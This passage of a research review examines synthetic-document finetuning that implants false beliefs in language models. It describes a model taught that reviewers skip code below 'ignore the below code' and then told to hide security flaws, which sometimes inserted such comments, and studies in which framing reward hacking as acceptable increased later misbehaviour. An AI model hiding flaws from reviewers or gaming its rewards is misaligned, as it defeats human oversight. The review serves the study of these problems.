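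The last row shows the limit of the method. A model trained to believe in inverse-cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Wang and colleagues found the same inconsistency. They taught a model that human reviewers always skip code below a comment such as "ignore the below code", then told it to hide security flaws in code. The model sometimes added such comments to its own code, but it almost always recognised the claim as false when shown descriptions of the true and false versions side by side.

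Training on a larger set of documents helps models learn blatant falsehoods, such as the claim about reviewers. When Slocum and colleagues trained repeatedly on 2,000 documents instead of once on 40,000, the share of direct questions answered in line with that claim fell from 80 to 50 per cent. The same reduction had little effect on more plausible facts.

The unedited model's probability of choosing the false answer also predicted how well an edit would hold. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, it accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation between facts on most measures. Part of that relationship is unsurprising, since a model that already leans towards the false answer needs to change less. The model's ratings of each fact's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted much less.

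One result suggests that firmly held beliefs can move more than uncertain ones. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used probes to estimate models' confidence in various statements before and after this kind of training. Confidence near 0 or 1 shifted more than confidence near 0.5, and it shifted towards the middle. But if the probes are noisy, extreme estimates would tend to move towards the middle on a second measurement even without training. A large shift can also leave confidence on the same side of 0.5.

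### Fitting in with everything else

These results suggest that common sense limits what editing can make a model believe. The claim about Dustin Johnson affects little beyond one golfer's career, while the claim about cakes conflicts with many recipes and with what the model has learned about how quickly the outside of a cake burns. The model can answer a direct question from the new documents without detecting this conflict, but when someone asks it to look for an error, it can find many contradictions with what it learned earlier.

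The four groups don't show which part of that older knowledge matters, because baking cakes at 450°F contradicts both a fact that appears very often in training text and many related facts. A fairer test would vary the two separately. Messi's birthplace is very widely reported, but little else would have to change if it were a different Argentine city. An obscure false claim about the chemistry of flour might contradict much more. If the birthplace were easy to change and the flour claim hard to teach, that would be good evidence that a new belief has to fit the surrounding ones. If the opposite happened, the frequency of the original fact would be the better explanation.

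Warnings in the training text did less to keep the models from believing false claims than their background knowledge did. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. This weakened belief in the blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on the others, although the models could identify the documents as false when asked. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that models trained on documents that flag a claim as false come to believe the claim. Follow-up experiments in *gabeorosan's Shortform* found that models mostly ignored a flat denial but believed the claim significantly less if the text attributed it to a known fiction writer or had a credible expert deny it.

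For most news, the limit should matter little. Messi's move to Inter Milan is invented, but it is an ordinary kind of event, like a golfer's choice of tour, and a model could accept it while still believing that stars draw crowds. Implanting the opposite belief, that signing a star empties a stadium, would probably be much harder, because the model would have to reconcile it with what it knows about concerts, films and other sports.

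### Did the model infer the consequence or read it?

A model that mentions higher maintenance costs may have inferred them or seen them in its training documents. The description used to generate the documents includes consequences, and 40,000 varied documents about hot ovens could easily mention repairs. Slocum and colleagues did not run the obvious control of removing every document that mentions a consequence and then asking the model about that consequence.

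In one example, the implanted false fact is that traders unconsciously prefer prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The description credits this to an invented researcher, cites brain scans at Stanford, and reports that a Swiss fund improved its predictions by 23 per cent. When asked whether a finance degree should require more psychology, the trained model said it should and cited the researcher, the scans and the fund. The recommendation took only a small inference, and the model recalled the evidence for it from training.

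In another experiment, they kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts had produced them. More variety made little difference on direct questions but greatly improved performance on indirect ones. They conclude that varied documents force the model to connect the fact with the rest of its knowledge. That may be right, but varied documents also cover more consequences, so recall alone would produce the same pattern.

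In another experiment, models trained on English documents gave equally strong answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, so they weren't repeating memorised English sentences. But the translated questions were about the fact itself, so the models could still be recalling its consequences from training rather than inferring them.

For the Fermi estimates, the judge is instructed to count an answer as fitting the false fact only if it treats a specific false detail, such as 450°F, as real. This prevents lucky guesses in the expected direction from counting, but it also means that the test does not measure whether a model can predict the direction of a change. A model that raised its estimate because it believed ovens ran hotter would get no credit if it did not mention a false detail. It could get full credit for mentioning 450°F and then giving the same figure as before.

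The printed answers to a question about the Fibonacci claim show the difference. Slocum and colleagues asked for the yearly tuition income of graduate programmes in the north-eastern United States that combine psychology with quantitative finance. If the claim were true, more students would presumably want such programmes. The model trained on documents estimated $66 million. The prompted model also cited the claim but estimated $23 million, close to the $23.4 million from the AlphaEdit model, which did not mention it. With only one answer from each model, the higher figure could be due to chance. Asking the question many times before and after training would show whether the implanted fact changes the estimate, and in which direction.

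Hase and colleagues' experiment in an artificial world gives another reason for caution. Each edit supplied only the new fact, and the model almost never inferred the new consequence. The synthetic documents also covered consequences, which may explain much of the difference between this result and the 70-billion-weight model's, though the comparison is loose.

### Mentioning the fact too often

A model that brought up oven temperatures at every opportunity would do well on tests that look for such mentions. Training on the synthetic documents alone did lead to some irrelevant mentions of the taught facts. After learning a false story about the drug Relyvrio, a model mentioned the drug when asked what to consider in choosing a career in health policy. The web pages and the tag greatly reduced these mentions without weakening belief much. Some mentions remained, so a little of the apparent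 generality may still come from a fact being unusually prominent.

Prominence can also distort the probes' results. The synthetic documents contain far more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the harder probe seems to rely partly on whether a statement is "normal". It may therefore flag some false statements because the documents presented them as surprising, even if the model believes them.

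### Pretending and giving way

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that implanted beliefs are open to the same two doubts as any other belief of a language model: the model may be playing a role, and its answer may depend on the context. Slocum and colleagues tested the first by telling an unedited model to pretend that the false fact was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinise its reasoning. It also tended to drop the pretence when a false answer would cause real harm, whereas the models trained on documents kept to all but the most blatant falsehoods. Pretending therefore doesn't explain the trained models' results well.

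The second doubt, that the arguments in the debates could be weak, is harder to dismiss. In the printed debate about Kansas, the opposing model argued that a margin of 52 to 48 was too narrow to have such immediate effects, but never gave the real result. When a simulated web search returned a full and accurate account, belief in the implanted facts fell substantially. Unedited models were about as easily swayed by a false account, so the drop reflects how heavily models rely on search results as well as how shallow the implanted beliefs are. Even so, a model with a search tool could lose an implanted belief the first time it looked the subject up.

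### Beliefs that fail to shape later learning

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the procedure at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, with a belief about values instead of a fact. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. The model then passed their versions of the tests for use in related tasks and resistance to challenge. Next, they trained it on coding problems that rewarded cheating. Models that learn to cheat in this way often start to misbehave more broadly, but a model that believed cheating was compatible with good behaviour should have been less prone to this.

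After learning to cheat, the models trained on the documents were more prone to misaligned behaviour, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models without the documents. However, putting the same reassurance in the prompt during training prevented the wider misbehaviour.

The documents were more effective when they linked cheating with particular ethical views, a connection the model did not already have. Models that then learned to cheat adopted those views. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Model Spec Midtraining*, that synthetic documents can determine which values a model acquires from identical later training. Jose and Stastny conclude that the method can add a new association but has difficulty overriding an old one, even when the model's answers suggest the old one is gone. If the same holds for facts, a model could pass every test about baking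 cakes at 450°F and still learn from the next baking book as though it had never stopped believing in 350°F.
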